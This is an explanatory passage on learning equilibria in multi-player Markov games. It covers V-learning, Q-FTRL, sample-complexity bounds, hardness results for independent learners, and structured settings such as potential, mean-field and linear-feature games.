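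The same procedure doesn't give a Nash equilibrium in general, as the crossing shows. Suppose the two drivers take turns. Each averages 0.7, while always waiting would have earned 0.6 and always going 0.5, so neither has any regret and the umpire's scheme is a CCE. Each driver goes half the time. If they kept these frequencies but tossed separate coins, they would be playing the 0.05-equilibrium of two fair coins. Averaging many rounds preserves the coordination between the players, but a Nash equilibrium requires them to randomize independently. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' individual strategies from a CCE do form a Nash equilibrium when played independently.

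A correlated equilibrium must also withstand the rules φ, which change an action after it is recommended, so each player needs low swap regret, the loss against the best such rule. A player can get this by running A copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each action the umpire might recommend. If copy a handles Tₐ of the rounds, its regret is about √(A·Tₐ). Since the Tₐ add up to T, the total regret is at most A·√T, and the number of rounds needed rises from A/ε² to A²/ε².

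### V-learning

In a Markov game, an action's payoff includes later rewards, which depend on how all the players act in later states. A player could treat each complete plan of play as an arm, but with five actions, five states and ten steps there are 5⁵⁰ plans, or about 9 × 10³⁴. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a small bandit at every state and step. An earlier version of the algorithm, published in 2020, was for two-player zero-sum games. Song and colleagues, and Weichao Mao and Tamer Başar, independently developed similar algorithms for many players.

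Each player runs V-learning alone and observes only the states, their own actions and their own rewards. For each state s and step h, the player stores an estimate V_h(s) of their own future reward, a count of visits, and a bandit algorithm with its current strategy. In the ten-player game on the track, each player stores 50 estimates and 50 bandits with five arms each. Algorithms adapted from single-agent Q-learning would store a value for each of the 488,281,250 combinations of state, step and joint action. Jin and colleagues identify this difference as the reason V-learning avoids the curse of multiagents.

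At the start, the player sets every V_h(s) to H − h + 1, the most that anyone can still earn from step h onwards. In each episode, on reaching state s at step h, the player draws an action from the bandit there, receives a reward r, and sees the next state s′. If this is the t-th visit, the player updates the estimate by

V_h(s) ← (1 − αₜ)·V_h(s) + αₜ·( r + V_{h+1}(s′) + βₜ ), with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t).

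The player caps the result at H − h + 1 when using it, but starts the next update from the uncapped value. The player also gives the bandit algorithm for state s and step h the chosen action's loss, (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H, which lies between 0 and 1.

The learning rate αₜ gives recent visits more weight because early visits relied on poor estimates of V_{h+1}. With H = 10, the latest tenth of the visits carries about 69 per cent of the weight and the first half carries about 0.05 per cent. The total weight that one visit receives across all later estimates is exactly 1 + 1/H under V-learning's rate. An error can therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e, as it passes back from the last step to the first. Under a plain average (αₜ = 1/t), the total weight would grow without limit, and early errors would keep affecting later estimates.

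The bonus βₜ is of order √(H³·A/t). It keeps the estimate optimistic by covering the regret of the bandit at that state and the randomness of the next state. With ten steps and five actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bonus is 10 after 50 visits, 7 after 100 and 0.7 after 10,000. A state that the players have seldom visited therefore keeps an estimate close to the maximum, which gives them a reason to go there.

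With high probability, no player could earn more than V_h(s) from state s and step h by changing only their own play while the others play as they have there. The proof works backwards from the last step. If this bound holds at step h + 1, the bandit at step h has learned from values at least as high as what the player could earn from there. The bandit's regret bound limits how much better any single action could have done than the actions it chose, and the bonus covers that difference.

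The number of episodes needed follows from adding up the bonuses. The proof also uses a pessimistic estimate, with bonuses subtracted, and the gap of the final policy is at most the average distance between the two estimates. Up to constants, this distance is the sum of the bonuses along an episode. If N_h(s) is the number of visits to s at step h in K episodes, all the bonuses at that state and step add up to about √(H³·A·N_h(s)). Over the S states, whose visits add up to K, the total is at most about √(H³·A·S·K). The H steps multiply this by H, which gives √(H⁵·S·A·K). Dividing by K gives the average per episode, and it falls to ε when

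K ≈ H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes.

The strategies from the last episode needn't be an equilibrium, because the guarantee concerns weighted averages of past strategies. Song and colleagues instead output what they call a certified policy. It first draws one of the K episodes at random. At state s in step 1, it draws one of the visits to s at that step before the chosen episode, using the weights that the learning rate αₜ gave them. Everyone plays the strategy they used on that visit. The policy then moves to the episode in which that visit took place and repeats the procedure at step 2, continuing this way through the later steps. It therefore replays the strategies whose results the value estimates averaged. All players must use the same random draws and keep the strategies from every episode.

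This output is not Markov, since the players' actions in a state depend on earlier draws as well as on the state and step. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, count this as a drawback and note that Constantinos Daskalakis and co-authors removed it in 2022 but needed many more samples. Later online algorithms learn Markov CCEs with a number of samples polynomial in the largest action count, according to the survey of earlier results in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026).

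Knowing more about the rewards doesn't necessarily improve the rate. In an electricity market, a household's payoff may depend only on its own consumption and total demand. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extends V-learning by letting each player use the observed total to work out the immediate reward of every action they could have taken. The players still learn about the future only from the action they took, and the guarantee remains about H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes. In simulations of a small power grid, the algorithm finished with smaller gaps than three other learning methods, so the extra information helped in practice.

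### Q-FTRL

Online, V-learning has to learn all the steps at once, so the bandits at step 1 train on estimates for step 2 that are still changing. A generative model removes this problem, because the learner can finish the last step before starting on the one before it. Li and colleagues' Q-FTRL algorithm works this way. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a family of no-regret methods that includes the exponential rule in Exp3.

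At each step h, starting from the last, Q-FTRL runs K rounds. In each round, for every player i, state s and action aᵢ, it draws the other players' actions from their current strategies and samples one next state from the simulator. It then updates a running estimate of aᵢ's value at s, using player i's reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Player i's new strategy gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. Since every action gets a sample in every round, the algorithm doesn't need Exp3's correction for actions that the player didn't try.

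After K rounds, the algorithm fixes the values for step h, including an optimistic bonus, and moves back to step h − 1. The joint policy at state s and step h is a weighted mixture of the K rounds' strategies. An umpire draws a round, and each player independently follows their own strategy from that round. The umpire draws a new round at every step, so the policy is Markov.

Each round takes S·Aᵢ draws for player i, so K rounds at each of H steps take K·S·H·ΣAᵢ draws, where ΣAᵢ is the sum of the players' action counts. Li and colleagues show that K ≈ H³/ε² rounds are enough to learn an ε-CCE. The plug-in method needs the same number of draws for each joint action, and the power of H comes down to 3 for a similar reason. Li and colleagues bound FTRL's regret in terms of the variances of the estimated payoffs and use the same variances to set the bonuses. Their theorem holds for any ε up to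 H, while the one for the plug-in method requires ε ≤ √H.

The table compares these guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column evaluates them for the ten-player game on the track, with S = 5, H = 10, five actions per player and ε = 1. The unit is a single draw or step of play, so one episode counts as ten.

| Method | Goal | Data | Cost | Ten-player game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
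| Plug-in, from Chen and colleagues | Nash, CCE | simulator | H⁴·S·∏Aᵢ/ε² draws | 488 billion |
| 2021 model-based algorithm, quoted by Song and colleagues | CCE | online | H⁴·S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² episodes | 24 trillion |
| V-learning, Jin and colleagues and Song and colleagues | CCE | online | H⁵·S·max Aᵢ/ε² episodes | 25 million |
| V-learning with low swap regret, Jin and colleagues | CE | online | H⁵·S·max Aᵢ²/ε² episodes | 125 million |
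| V-learning with low swap regret, Song and colleagues | CE | online | H⁶·S·max Aᵢ²/ε² episodes | 1.25 billion |
| Q-FTRL, Li and colleagues | CCE | simulator | H⁴·S·ΣAᵢ/ε² draws | 2.5 million |
| Lower bound, Li and colleagues | Nash, CE, CCE | simulator | H⁴·S·max Aᵢ/ε² draws | 250,000 |

With ten players and five actions each, the plug-in method's sample complexity includes a factor of 9,765,625, the number of joint actions. The corresponding factor is 50 for Q-FTRL, the sum of the players' action counts, and 5 for V-learning, the largest action count. Adding an eleventh player with five actions would multiply the plug-in method's sample complexity by five, increase Q-FTRL's by 10%, and change V-learning's only through a logarithmic factor.

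The theorem for Q-FTRL contains a logarithm to the fourth power, which comes to about 900,000 for this game and a 1 per cent chance of failure. If the unspecified constants in the theorems are 1, Q-FTRL's guarantee requires 2.2 trillion draws and the plug-in method's requires 17 trillion, a much smaller advantage than the table suggests. But with fifteen players, the figures would be 3.6 trillion and about 66,000 trillion.

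The plug-in method can also be better when there are few players. In two-player zero-sum Markov games, V-learning finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in about H⁵·S·max Aᵢ/ε² episodes, while the best model-based algorithm that Jin and colleagues cite needs H³·S·A₁·A₂/ε². V-learning's bound is smaller only if the player with fewer actions has more than H² of them.

Some recent algorithms approach a CCE in far fewer iterations. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, prove that the gap falls in proportion to (log T)/T over T iterations, compared with 1/√T for ordinary no-regret learning. In every iteration, however, an oracle gives each player the exact average reward and next-state probabilities for each of that player's own actions. A learner who has to estimate these from samples still needs on the order of 1/ε² samples,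 for the same reason that detecting a coin's bias of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² flips.

### A lower bound from one player's problem

Li and colleagues obtain the lower bound in the table by embedding a single-agent problem in a game, starting from known results on how many samples a single agent needs. The following problem shows where the bound comes from.

In the first half of an episode, the player stays in the same state with probability 1 − 1/H at each step. Otherwise they move permanently to either a good state, which gives reward 1 at every remaining step, or a bad state, which gives reward 0. These are equally likely, except that at each state and step, one secret action raises the probability of moving to the good state rather than the bad one by a constant times ε/H. The player leaves during the first half with probability about 0.39, and the good state is then worth at least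 H/2 more than the bad one. With a suitable constant, a policy that usually misses the secret action is more than ε worse than optimal.

A draw gives information about the coin only if the player leaves, which happens with probability 1/H. Detecting a bias of ε/H takes about H²/ε² flips, or about H³/ε² draws. Each combination of state, step and action has its own coin, and the gap depends on the worst starting state, so the learner has to do well in all of them. With S states and A₁ actions, the learner needs on the order of H⁴·S·A₁/ε² draws in total.

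This extends to a game with m players in which the player with the most actions, say player 1, faces the single player's problem. The other players have the required number of actions, but their actions have no effect. Player m receives the negative of player 1's reward, which makes the game zero-sum, and everyone else receives 0.

Suppose an algorithm finds an ε-CCE of this game. Player 1 could switch to the best policy of the original problem and earn its full value whatever the others do, so player 1 must already earn within ε of that value. Player 1's part of the joint policy therefore solves the original problem to within ε. An agent facing that problem could run the algorithm, ignoring the dummy actions whenever it draws a sample, so the algorithm can't need fewer draws than the single-agent bound. Like any lower bound for CCE, this one also applies to CE and Nash equilibria.

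Counted in episodes, the bound is H³·S·max Aᵢ/ε². V-learning's rate for CCE is above this by a factor of H².

### The sum or the maximum

With a simulator, the best upper bound on the number of samples scales with the sum of the players' action counts, while the lower bound scales with the largest action count. For ten players with equal action counts, the sum is ten times the largest count.

The proof of the lower bound gives a hard problem to one player. In a normal-form game, giving one to every player does not raise the bound to the sum of the players' action counts. If each player has their own set of coins, a joint action flips one coin for each player, so the learner can test all the sets in parallel. Q-FTRL's sample complexity grows with the sum because it draws separate samples for each player. In V-learning, each joint action is a sample for every player, since each player drew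 their own part of it from their own strategy.

A learner with a simulator can also run V-learning by simulating whole episodes. This takes about H⁶·S·max Aᵢ/ε² draws, fewer than Q-FTRL when ΣAᵢ is more than H² times max Aᵢ. With equal action counts and H = 10, V-learning has the better guarantee when there are more than 100 players. The best known guarantee therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of m or H², whichever is smaller. No known algorithm combines V-learning's dependence on the number of players with Q-FTRL's dependence on the horizon.

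Wang also uses one simulator draw for several players, but in the harder setting of distributionally robust Markov games. There, each player judges a policy by its value under the worst next-state probabilities within a given distance of the simulator's. Suppose a player's future is worth 0 in one state and 1 in another, and the worst case can move up to 1/2 of the total probability from the better state to the worse one. If the other players are equally likely to send the player to either state, the worst-case values of the two outcomes are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If the learner averages the outcomes first, each state has probability 1/2, and the worst case of that mixture is 0. Because the two results differ, a single next state can't give an estimate that is correct on average, the way it does in V-learning and Q-FTRL.

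Wang's algorithm instead takes a batch of next states for each joint action, and every player uses the same batch. It finds a robust CCE in about

S·max Aᵢ·H⁵·D⁴/ε⁴ draws,

where D is H or the reciprocal of the smallest allowed distance, whichever is less. The fourth power of 1/ε arises because the number of rounds and the size of each batch both grow as 1/ε². An earlier plug-in method needs S·H³·D·∏Aᵢ/ε² draws. For the ten-player game with D = 10 and ε = 1, the figures are 25 billion draws for Wang's algorithm and 488 billion for the plug-in method, but for ε below about 0.23 the plug-in method has the smaller guarantee. Wang's result doesn't settle the question for ordinary Markov games, where D = H and its bound becomes S·max Aᵢ·H⁹/ε⁴.

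Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, so that learning an equilibrium takes about H⁴·S·max Aᵢ/ε² samples. V-learning makes this plausible for CCE because its sample complexity already scales with max Aᵢ, though with more factors of H. For Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, the upper and lower bounds already match, since the sum of the two action counts is at most twice the larger one. The conjecture is less settled for CE because the sample complexity of known algorithms grows with the square of max Aᵢ.

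The conjecture can't hold for Nash equilibria with many players. In a normal-form game where each player has two actions, H and S are 1 and max Aᵢ is 2, so the formula gives about 2/ε² draws for any number of players m. But Rubinstein's lower bound grows exponentially with m.

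## What stays hard when players act independently

The polynomial rates for CCE rely on players coordinating when they use what they have learned. V-learning and Q-FTRL both output policies that need an umpire, or at least a random signal that every player sees, to choose which past strategies everyone replays. Competing firms, or programs trained by different companies, may have no such signal. They can then only randomise independently, so their joint policy in any episode is a product policy.

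Players in a normal-form game don't need a shared signal while they learn, because each can keep its regret low by running a bandit algorithm alone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, twenty players with two actions each can reduce their average regret to 1/200 in about 80,000 rounds. They need a shared signal only if they later want to replay those rounds as a CCE.

V-learning seemed to offer the same in Markov games, because its players also learn independently and use the shared signal only at the end. Write πᵗ for the joint policy in episode t. Player i's regret after T episodes is

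max over π′ᵢ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ],

where π′ᵢ may react to everything that player i has seen so far in the episode. The hope was for an algorithm that each player could run alone and that would give everyone sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T.

### The exponential bound

Foster and colleagues prove that in an unknown game with many players, finding a limited number of product policies that give every player low average regret can require exponentially many samples in the number of players. Payoffs are scaled so that a whole episode is worth at most 1. For some constants c and ε, any algorithm that outputs between 2 and e^(cm) product policies under which every player's average regret is at most ε/(10m) must make at least 2^Ω(m) queries on some game with m + 1 players. The numbers of states, steps and actions per player in this game are all at most 2m⁶,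 so it is not large in other respects.

The theorem holds even if the algorithm controls all the players centrally, has unlimited computation, and gets the exact next-state probabilities and rewards from each query. An online learner that outputs one policy per episode can't avoid needing exponentially many samples by playing longer, because more than e^(cm) episodes is also an exponential number.

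A shared signal makes the problem easy again. Over a million episodes, the players can run V-learning for the first 10,000 and then use the signal to replay its output for the other 990,000. The learning episodes add at most about 10,000 to each player's regret. The output has a gap of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the remaining episodes add about 9,900. These figures leave out the factors for H, S and A. In general, the regret over T episodes grows like T^(2/3).

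### How a short list of policies gives itself away

If T product policies give every player low regret, choosing one of them at random and playing it for a whole episode is an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues call a CCE that mixes few product policies a sparse CCE. A CCE with only one product policy is a Nash equilibrium, while a large enough mixture can represent any joint distribution. According to *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023), standard no-regret learning in normal-form games finds an ε-CCE that mixes only on the order of (log A)/ε² product strategies. For five actions and ε = 0.05, (log A)/ε² is about 640.

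Longer games are different. Suppose the umpire in rock-paper-scissors draws one move at random and both players repeat it for ten rounds. This scheme mixes three product policies, and every round is a tie. A player who fixes a plan in advance gains nothing on average by leaving the scheme. But a player who sees the opponent open with rock can win the other nine rounds with paper, so the scheme is not a CCE. If the umpire draws a new move for every round, the opening move gives no information about later moves and the scheme is a CCE, but it now mixes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 product policies.

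V-learning and Q-FTRL also make new draws at every step. Foster and colleagues calculate that V-learning's output after K episodes can be written as a mixture of K^(KHS+1) product policies, which is far too many to play through one by one.

An opponent's first moves usually give only partial evidence of which policy is in use, so the proof uses an aggregation method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1990. The deviating player knows the list of T policies and starts with equal weight on each. After every round, the player applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the opponent's actual move. The weighted average of the policies is a forecast of the opponent's next move, and the player chooses the best reply to that forecast.

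The forecast's error in a round is the most by which it misjudges the probability of any event. With T policies on the list, the expected errors over R rounds add up to at most √(R·ln T). For a million policies and 10,000 rounds, that is an average of at most 0.037 a round. T has to be roughly exponential in ε²·R for the list to prevent an average gain of ε.

### From a sparse CCE to a Nash equilibrium

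The proof takes a normal-form game G whose Nash equilibria are hard to find and builds a Markov game in which the players play G many times per episode and can see each other's past moves. Suppose an algorithm finds a sparse CCE of this Markov game, which is a mixture of a few policies. If none of these policies ever had the players near a Nash equilibrium of G, some player could gain by switching in every round, and a player who forecasts the others' moves well would collect most of that gain, so the mixture would not be a CCE. At least one policy must therefore prescribe an approximate Nash equilibrium of G in some round, and a search through these policies will find it.

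This works if each policy fixes in advance what the players do in each round. If policies react to past play, the other players could punish a deviation by playing to minimise the deviator's payoff for the rest of the episode. Such threats can sustain behaviour that is far from any Nash equilibrium of G. Game theorists call this the folk theorem.

To rule out punishment, Foster and colleagues borrow a device that Christian Borgs and co-authors published in 2008. They add a player called the kibitzer, after the Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. In each round, the kibitzer names a player and an action, and receives the amount that this player would have gained by switching to it. The named player loses that amount and everyone else gets 0. If both drivers at the crossing toss fair coins to decide whether to go, the kibitzer earns 0.05 on average by advising driver 1 to wait. If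 both drivers go with probability 1/3, no advice earns anything on average.

The other players cannot hold the kibitzer's average payoff below 0, because naming a player's best reply always earns at least 0 on average. The other m players can likewise keep their losses near 0 by forecasting each other's play and choosing best replies. Payoffs in each round sum to zero, so in an ε-CCE each of the m players gets at least about −ε, the kibitzer gets at most about mε, and no deviation can earn the kibitzer more than about (m + 1)ε. One such deviation is to forecast the others' play and give the best advice available, so that advice must gain very little in some rounds. In those rounds the other players are close to a Nash equilibrium of G.

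An algorithm can use this to extract the equilibrium by simulating an episode with a forecasting kibitzer, stopping at the first round in which the best advice is worth almost nothing, and returning that round's forecasts. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/3, and the algorithm can try again if it fails. Since each query to the Markov game takes at most two payoff queries to G, Rubinstein's exponential bound for Nash equilibria also applies to the Markov game.

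The factor m + 1 is why the theorem requires an accuracy of order 1/m. It also makes the games very long, because the forecasts must be accurate enough to detect such small gains. The proof uses about m⁵ rounds per episode, which is at least 100,000 for ten players and a kibitzer, so the theorem leaves open whether ten players who meet for ten steps face any such difficulty. The deviation also requires a player to know every policy on the list.

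Independent learning becomes possible under a weaker standard of regret. Liad Erez and co-authors showed in 2022 that if all players run a certain algorithm in a known game, no player's regret against Markov policies, which react only to the current state and step, grows faster than T^(3/4). Policies that also use the history can earn much more. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which player 2 picks one of two actions at random and then repeats it. Player 1 earns 1/2 if player 2's first action is action 1, and another 1/2 for matching player 2 at the second step. Every Markov policy earns 1/2 on average, while a player who remembers the first reward can earn 3/4.

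### Two and three players

With two or three players, the obstacle is computing time. Foster and colleagues prove that, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can take the description of a two-player Markov game and output a sequence of product Markov policies that gives both players sublinear regret. V-learning runs in polynomial time and plays product Markov policies while it learns, so under the same assumption it does not give its players sublinear regret during learning.

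For policies that may react to the past, the same kind of result holds with three players, one of them the kibitzer, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD problems quickly either. It is not known whether two players are enough. Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2005 for exact Nash equilibria of infinitely repeated two-player games, and Foster and colleagues say that it extends to games of finite length. A hard two-player example would therefore have to be more than a repeated game.

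### Policies that depend only on the state

Some difficulties remain even with a shared signal. In games with no last step, players discount the future, multiplying the reward at step h by γ^(h−1) for some γ below 1. A natural goal in these games is a stationary Markov CCE, in which the umpire's recommendation depends only on the current state, not on the time. Such a policy is short to write down, and a single agent can easily learn a near-optimal stationary policy.

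Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that computing a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard even for two players who take turns, with discount factor γ = 1/2 and constant accuracy. Only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a CCE is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, each state belongs to a player with two actions, and the probability of the first action represents a number in a circuit. Rewards and transitions give the player an incentive to set that number correctly, for example to the sum of the numbers at two other states. The connections can run in loops, so finding an equilibrium means finding numbers that satisfy every gate at once.

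This version requires the policy to be an equilibrium from every state. If the policy only has to be an equilibrium from the starting distribution, the proof of hardness at constant accuracy depends on the unproven "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Without the conjecture, the proof covers only accuracies proportional to 1/S.

The hardness does not depend on turn-taking. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for two-player games in which one player controls all the transitions and both affect the rewards. In these games a CCE can involve real coordination. They also note that the problem becomes easy if a random seed, drawn once at the start, picks a stationary policy for each player for the whole game. The seed can then correlate the players' recommendations across states, and the guarantee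 is against switching to another stationary policy.

These limits all concern computing time, and they disappear if the policy can depend on the step. Play at step h then has to be consistent only with play at later steps, so a known game can be solved backwards from the last step. For unknown games, Daskalakis and colleagues give the algorithm SPoCMAR. It keeps a collection of policies that reach the states found so far, uses them to train bandit algorithms at each step from the last to the first, and treats rarely visited states as though they gave the maximum reward. If the resulting policy reaches a new state often enough, SPoCMAR adds the policy to the collection and starts again. Otherwise it returns the policy.

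SPoCMAR needs about H¹⁰·S³·max Aᵢ/ε³ episodes to learn a policy that depends only on the state and the step. For the ten-player game on the track with ε = 1, that is about 6 trillion episodes, compared with 2.5 million for V-learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. Farina and colleagues cite a later algorithm whose sample complexity grows only as 1/ε², and list the best possible rate as an open problem. SPoCMAR's players also need shared random bits while they learn, because they must replay earlier joint policies to return to distant states.

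### Agents that share no signal

If several agents train separately, stop learning, and then play together without a common signal, their joint behaviour is a product policy. A product policy is an equilibrium only if it is a Nash equilibrium, so with many players the exponential bound for Nash equilibria applies. A CCE can be learned from fewer samples, but this doesn't help because the agents can't carry out the learned policy without a common signal. Two-player zero-sum games are again the exception.

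Agents that keep learning as they play may do well in many games, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee them low regret in every game. The proofs use an opponent that recognises from the first moves which version of an agent it is facing. An agent that picks one of its saved versions at random for each long episode is vulnerable to such an opponent unless it has exponentially many versions.

The missing signal can be short. To replay V-learning's output in the ten-player game, the agents make eleven shared draws per episode, each among at most 2.5 million possibilities, which takes a few hundred random bits. They could agree on these bits before they are separated and need no further communication. But a CCE doesn't rule out gains from deviating after seeing the signal, and an agent that holds the bits and copies of the others' stored strategies could work out their next moves.

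## Games with structure that lowers the cost

The exponential bounds for Nash equilibria come from families of games in which a learner who knows some payoffs can infer almost nothing about the rest. Many real games have more structure. For example, commuters care how many people take their road, not who they are, and members of a team share one score. Some kinds of structure reduce the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium to a polynomial in the number of players, m. Others help when the state space is too large to list.

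### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function Φ of the joint policy tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever one player switches policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The crossing is a potential game, with Φ equal to 0.2 when both drivers wait, 0.4 when one goes and 0 when both go. If driver 1 stops waiting while driver 2 waits, driver 1's payoff rises from 0.8 to 1, and Φ also rises by 0.2. If driver 2 then goes too, driver 2's payoff and Φ both fall by 0.4. A team whose members all receive the same reward also plays a potential game, with the shared payoff as Φ. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. Two players who take turns switching to the winning reply gain every time but eventually return to where they started. Φ would have to rise with every switch, so it could not return to its starting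 value.

In a Markov potential game, the equation holds for total payoffs over an episode. Song and colleagues learn a Nash equilibrium of such a game with Nash-CA (for "coordinate ascent"). Each player starts with a deterministic policy. In each round, the players first estimate their current payoffs by playing about H²/ε² episodes. Then each player in turn looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs fixed. The fixed opponents are then part of the environment, so a standard single-agent algorithm finds a near-best reply in about H³·S·Aᵢ/ε² episodes. If the largest estimated gain exceeds ε/2, the player with that gain switches to the better policy and a new round begins. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

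The estimates are accurate enough that every switch truly gains at least ε/4, so every switch raises Φ by at least ε/4. If Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max, there can be at most 4Φ_max/ε switches. Multiplying by the cost of a round gives

Φ_max · H³ · S · ΣAᵢ / ε³ episodes

for small ε, where Φ_max is at most m·H. For the ten-player game on the track with ε = 1, supposing it had a potential, this comes to 25 million episodes. A lower-order term in the theorem, which is larger at this coarse accuracy, adds another 125 million. The total is 1.5 billion steps of play, against 24 trillion for the model-based online algorithm. Nash-CA's guarantee stays ahead until ε falls below about ΣAᵢ/∏Aᵢ, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ here.

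Only one player switches per round because simultaneous switches can cycle forever. If both drivers at the crossing are waiting and both switch, they both go. If both then switch back, they are both waiting again.

Nash-CA returns an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Song and colleagues prove that learning such an equilibrium takes at least on the order of H²·ΣAᵢ/ε² episodes, even when all players share one reward. The number of samples must therefore grow with the sum of the action counts, whereas V-learning's rate for CCE depends only on the largest. It remains open whether the third factor of 1/ε in Nash-CA's rate is necessary.

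### Players with little influence

A game is λ-Lipschitz if no player can change another's payoff by more than λ by switching actions. Suppose there are m players and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If λ is below ε/(2m), the other players together cannot change a player's payoff by more than ε/2, so the players reach an ε-equilibrium if each chooses a best reply to the same arbitrary joint action. Finding these replies takes at most one query for each action of each player.

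Games in which each of the m players has influence of about 1/m are more interesting, because the players' combined influence then matters. Goldberg and Katzman describe an earlier algorithm for such games with two actions per player. It finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with ε slightly above 1/8, using a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with m. This approximation is coarse, but better than the ε = 1/2 that players get without any queries by choosing each action with equal probability.

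Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya proved in 2013 that a λ-Lipschitz game has a pure ε-Nash equilibrium whenever ε is at least λ·√(8m·ln(2Am)). Their proof draws one joint action from a mixed Nash equilibrium. Each player's payoffs depend on many small independent influences, which mostly cancel out, so there is a positive probability that no player can gain more than ε by switching actions.

Goldberg and Katzman prove that finding a pure ε-equilibrium of a λ-Lipschitz game with m players and two actions each takes λ²·2^Ω(mλ/ε) queries, even where Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem guarantees that one exists. At the largest λ the theorem allows, mλ/ε is about 4 for a thousand players and 91 for a million, so the exponent grows roughly like √m instead of m. When λ = 1/m, mλ/ε is 1/ε for any number of players.

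The proof replaces each player of a hard game with a population of k copies, each of which plays against the average behaviour of the other populations. In the crossing example, 300 copies of each driver reproduce the mixed equilibrium when 100 go and 200 wait, and each copy has only 1/300 of the original driver's influence. An equilibrium of the population game in which no copy randomises is therefore a well-supported Nash equilibrium of the original game, to which Babichenko's exponential bound applies.

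Small influence doesn't help deterministic algorithms much either. They still need exponentially many queries to find an ε-CE with ε below λ·(A − 1)/A.

Anonymous games add the condition that a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many other players choose each action. With 1,000 players and two actions, this reduces each player's payoffs from 2^1000 numbers to 2,000, one for each action and each count of the others. Goldberg and Katzman cite an algorithm that, without randomising, finds a 3λ-equilibrium from about m·log m individual payoffs for m players, or roughly 10,000 in this example.

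### Very large crowds

Mean-field games also assume that the players are interchangeable, with the same rewards and transition rules. They replace the m individual players with an infinite population and track only the share of players in each state, called the mean field. An equilibrium is a policy that is optimal for one player given the mean field that results when everyone follows that policy.

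In a mean-field game, a learner has to estimate only one unknown model, which describes how a single player's reward and next state depend on the player's own state and action and on the crowd. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder than Single-Agent RL* (2024) gives sample bounds for Nash equilibria that don't depend on the number of players, and identifies cases in which learning takes as few samples as it does for one agent.

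The mean-field equilibrium is defined for infinitely many players, but real games have finitely many. According to *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average of a bounded quantity over m players typically differs from its mean by an amount of order 1/√m. If 10,000 players move independently, the share in any one state typically fluctuates by at most about half a percentage point.

Whether such small errors stay small depends on the dynamics. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, bound the gap of the mean-field policy in the real game by about

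H² · (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)·√m),

where L limits how much a difference between two crowds can grow in one step. Take ten steps, accept a gap of 1, and ignore constants. If differences halve at each step (L = 1/2), 40,000 players are enough. If they can persist (L = 1), the bound requires a million, and if they can double, about 10 billion.

The growth with H can't be avoided in general. Yardim and colleagues construct games in which the mean-field policy has a gap proportional to H, the largest possible up to a constant factor, unless m is at least of order 2^H. In the doubling case, for example, a million players produce a random imbalance of about one in a thousand, which ten doublings turn into an imbalance of order one. For an episode of 30 steps, 2^H is about a billion.

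In discounted infinite-horizon games, the error can also fall slowly as the number of players, m, grows. It falls as 1/√m when the crowd's dynamics never enlarge differences, but otherwise it can fall as slowly as m^(−log₂(1/γ)), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, going from one player to a million reduces this bound by only 18 per cent.

Yardim and colleagues also prove that computing an equilibrium of a mean-field game is PPAD-complete in general, even when rewards and transitions are linear and the crowd has no effect on transitions. The efficient algorithms they survey for discounted games, some needing on the order of 1/ε² samples, assume dynamics that shrink differences and add a term to the rewards that smooths the players' choices. That term shifts the equilibrium, and more data doesn't remove the shift.

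### Linear features

Every rate so far that grows with the number of states is useless for a game like Go, which has up to 3³⁶¹ board positions. The usual remedy is function approximation. The learner describes each situation by d features and assumes, for example, that values are a weighted sum of them. It then has d weights to estimate at each step, however many states there are.

Most earlier theories of linear function approximation for games used features of the joint action, so in a tabular game the feature dimension d is S·∏Aᵢ, which grows exponentially with the number of players (the curse of multiagents). Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, instead give each player separate features of the state and that player's own action. They assume that each player's values are linear in these features whenever the other players' policies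 are fixed. With these features, d is at most S·max Aᵢ in a tabular game.

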